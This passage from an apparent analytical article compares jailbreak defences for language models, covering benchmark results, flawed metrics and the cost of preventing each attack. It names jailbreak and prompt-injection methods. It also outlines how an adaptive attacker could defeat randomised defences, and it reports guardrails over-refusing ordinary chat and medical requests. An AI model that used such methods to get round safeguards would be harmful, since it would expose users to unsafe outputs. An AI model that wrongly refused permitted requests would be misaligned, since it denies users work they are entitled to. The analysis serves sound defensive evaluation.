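| Hidden State Guard | 92% | 88% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| SelfReminder | 91% | 31% | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s |
| CircuitBreaker | 77% | 71% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 58% | 69% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 39% | 45% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |

Hidden State Guard gave the best protection, but it stopped less than half of the otherwise successful attacks from ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several messages, and from Multijail, which uses other languages. SelfReminder worked far better on Llama 3 than on Mistral, probably because it relies on the model's own safety training. Aligner was the slowest and protected least on Llama 3. It also lowered accuracy by rewriting correct answers. CircuitBreaker lowered accuracy slightly, and the other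 three defences hardly lowered it at all.

By the same definitions, SmoothLLM added about 2,850 tokens and 63 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1. Both figures are higher than Aligner's, though the hardware and requests differed.

Some of the overhead figures are uncertain. Xu and colleagues write that SelfReminder adds fewer than 50 tokens per round and that Aligner often adds more than 4,000, but this does not match their table, which may count something different. They also write that Hidden State Guard's model has 7 billion parameters, which would need about 14 GB at two bytes each. Their table lists 5.9 GB, which suggests that the model was compressed. If so, the memory comparison with Llama Guard is unfair. CircuitBreaker's 0.2 seconds of overhead must come from noise or longer answers, because the retrained model needs no extra computation per token.

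The defence success rate is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many attacks the defence prevents. On the undefended Llama 3, LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97% of the time, and an attack that makes small random changes to the text succeeded 11% of the time. A defence that stopped every successful attack would score 100% against both, but it would prevent 97 successes per hundred attempts by LLM-Adaptive and 11 per hundred by the other attack.

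The ratio is also unstable when few attacks succeed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the number of successful AutoDAN attacks rose from two in 100 to three with SmoothLLM, which gives a defence success rate of −50%. Xu and colleagues report five rates of exactly zero and none below zero, so they may have recorded zero when more attacks succeeded with a defence than without it.

Security Cube does not measure false alarms separately. Its ordinary tasks were mathematics, logic and questions about American football, which a safety filter has little reason to refuse. A defence could therefore refuse many medical questions without changing these scores. The time measure is a simple difference, so it does not show slow requests, the delay to the first token or the effect of heavy traffic.

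### A combined score that rewards doing nothing

In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues measure false alarms, attack success, the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through, and the differences in average response time and peak memory. They count an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gives the response the highest of five harmfulness scores, so a partly harmful answer does not count.

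Measuring the share of attacks that a guardrail lets through helps show how much of the protection comes from the guardrail and how much from the model. The perplexity filter let through 95.8% of attacks, but only 23.9% succeeded. That is almost the same success rate as without a guardrail, so nearly all the protection came from Llama 3. SmoothLLM let through 49.0% of attacks.

The ranking is less useful, because a guardrail that did nothing would beat seven of the 13 that Wang and colleagues ranked. They rescaled each of five measures so that the best guardrail scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged the five scores. A guardrail that did nothing would score about 0.39 for attack success, 0 for letting every attack through, and about 1 each for delay, memory and false alarms, which averages 0.68. SmoothLLM averaged 0.57. GuardReasoner reading only the request had the lowest attack success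 rate but came last, at 0.51.

An operator can first set limits, for example at most 0.1% extra false alarms and a response that starts within two seconds. The operator can then compare the defences that meet those limits by how many attacks each prevents relative to its cost.

### Tests that miss the attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested safety with the plainly unsafe questions from XSTest, which contain no attack strings for SmoothLLM to disrupt. Six models accepted an average of 18.5% of these questions without a defence and 16.9% with SmoothLLM.

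Zhang and colleagues recommend methods such as SmoothLLM against advanced token-level attacks where overhead matters less. Other papers support this for GCG, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it in their experiments. They also say that simple rules, such as a perplexity filter, are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. Their filter refused more than 40% of ordinary chat requests, so this second recommendation seems to rest only on the filter's accuracy and low overhead.

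The test for a service that reads documents or emails written by others should also include prompt injections. Wang and colleagues tried 203 of them on the guardrails that use a language model. These guardrails detected only a modest share, even though most of them had reduced jailbreaks.

### A single-pass check at the same cost

A vote that protects better than no defence may still be a poor use of money, because having the main model check the answer once can cost much less. In the earlier price example, ten copies add $0.045 per request. Having the main model read the 500-token request and the 400-token answer, then write a five-token verdict, adds about $0.002, or about $0.012 if it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

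The comparison should give the single-pass system the same total budget as the vote, with the difference spent on, for example, a larger model or human reviewers. On a service with a million requests a day, the vote adds $45,000 to the daily cost. If a check flagged 1% of requests, the same money would pay for human review at $4.50 per flagged request.

The operator should also adjust both defences to the same false-alarm rate before comparing attack success, since a stricter threshold can make any detector look more protective. The tests should cover the service's own subjects, because a defence can reduce accuracy much more in some subjects than in others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard left Llama 3.1's score on MMLU-Pro mathematics unchanged but cut it from 53% to 15% in health and from 31% to 9% in law. The health and law scores are close to the 10% expected from guessing,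 which suggests that Llama Guard blocked most of the answers. SmoothLLM lowered the health score by only two points, so it might be the better choice for a medical service unless the operator can configure Llama Guard differently.

### Attackers who know the defence

Stored attack prompts test only whether a defence stops attacks designed for a different system. Three of the nine attacks in Wang and colleagues' study (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming) adjusted their prompts to the guarded system's responses. Their average success rate was 51% without a guardrail, 50% with SmoothLLM and 33% with WildGuard reading the request. SmoothLLM did much better against GCG, but the researchers had optimised those attack strings against the unguarded model.

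A thorough test would give the attackers the defence's code and settings, including the judge's list of refusal phrases. They could then write prompts that repeat the important words, so that random changes rarely spoil every mention, or practise against a version that uses fewer copies and needs less compute. The test would also have them spend as much effort attacking the single-pass check.

The result also depends on how much effort the attackers are allowed. Against undefended Llama 3, PAIR used about 74,000 tokens and 112 seconds per harmful request, and LLM-Adaptive used 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes. The operator should fix a budget of attempts, tokens and time, then report the share of harmful requests answered after one attempt, ten attempts and the whole budget. These shares can differ greatly if the defence makes new random changes each time.

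### The cost of preventing one successful attack

With these measurements, the operator can calculate what each prevented success costs:

cost per prevented success = c / (r × Δ)

The cost of preventing one successful attack is c/(rΔ), where c is the added cost per request, r is the share of requests that are attacks, and Δ is the fall in the attack success rate. If ten copies add $0.045 per request, one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the attack success rate falls by 50 percentage points, the defence prevents one successful attack per 2,000 requests, at a cost of $90.

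False alarms and worse answers add to this. Suppose the defence wrongly refuses an extra 1% of harmless requests, each costing the operator $1 in complaints and lost business. Suppose also that another 5% of harmless requests get a wrong answer instead of a right one, at $0.50 each. The cost per prevented success is then:

| Attacks | Computation | False alarms | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
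| 1 in 100 requests | $9 | $2 | $5 | $16 |
| 1 in 1,000 requests | $90 | $20 | $50 | $160 |
| 1 in 10,000 requests | $900 | $200 | $500 | $1,600 |

The attack rate has the largest effect on the cost per prevented success, and it is hard to measure. If the operator labels 10,000 random requests and finds ten attacks, the true rate could be between about 0.5 and 1.8 per thousand. Computation alone would then cost between about $50 and $190 per prevented success.

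The 50-point fall may also be optimistic for a current model. Without a defence, attacks on o1-mini succeeded only 16.8% of the time on average. At that rate, even a perfect defence would cost at least $268 in computation per prevented success. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3 by 11 points, which would bring the cost to $409 with ten copies. Across all nine attacks, it prevented no successes on balance, so the cost per prevented success is undefined.

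The calculation can also help in choosing a design. At one attack per thousand requests, answering the original request after the vote raises the computation cost from $90 to $100 per successful attack prevented but removes the $50 cost of wrong answers, so the total falls from $160 to $120. Judging only the first 20 tokens of each copy's response lowers the total to $44, if the shorter responses reveal attacks equally well.

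Suppose a single-pass check costs $0.002 per request and achieves 40 of the 50 points, with the same false alarms. The check then spends $5 on computation for each successful attack it prevents. Replacing it with the ten-copy vote would add $0.043 per request to gain the remaining 10 points. That is $430 for each additional successful attack prevented, before counting any wrong answers.
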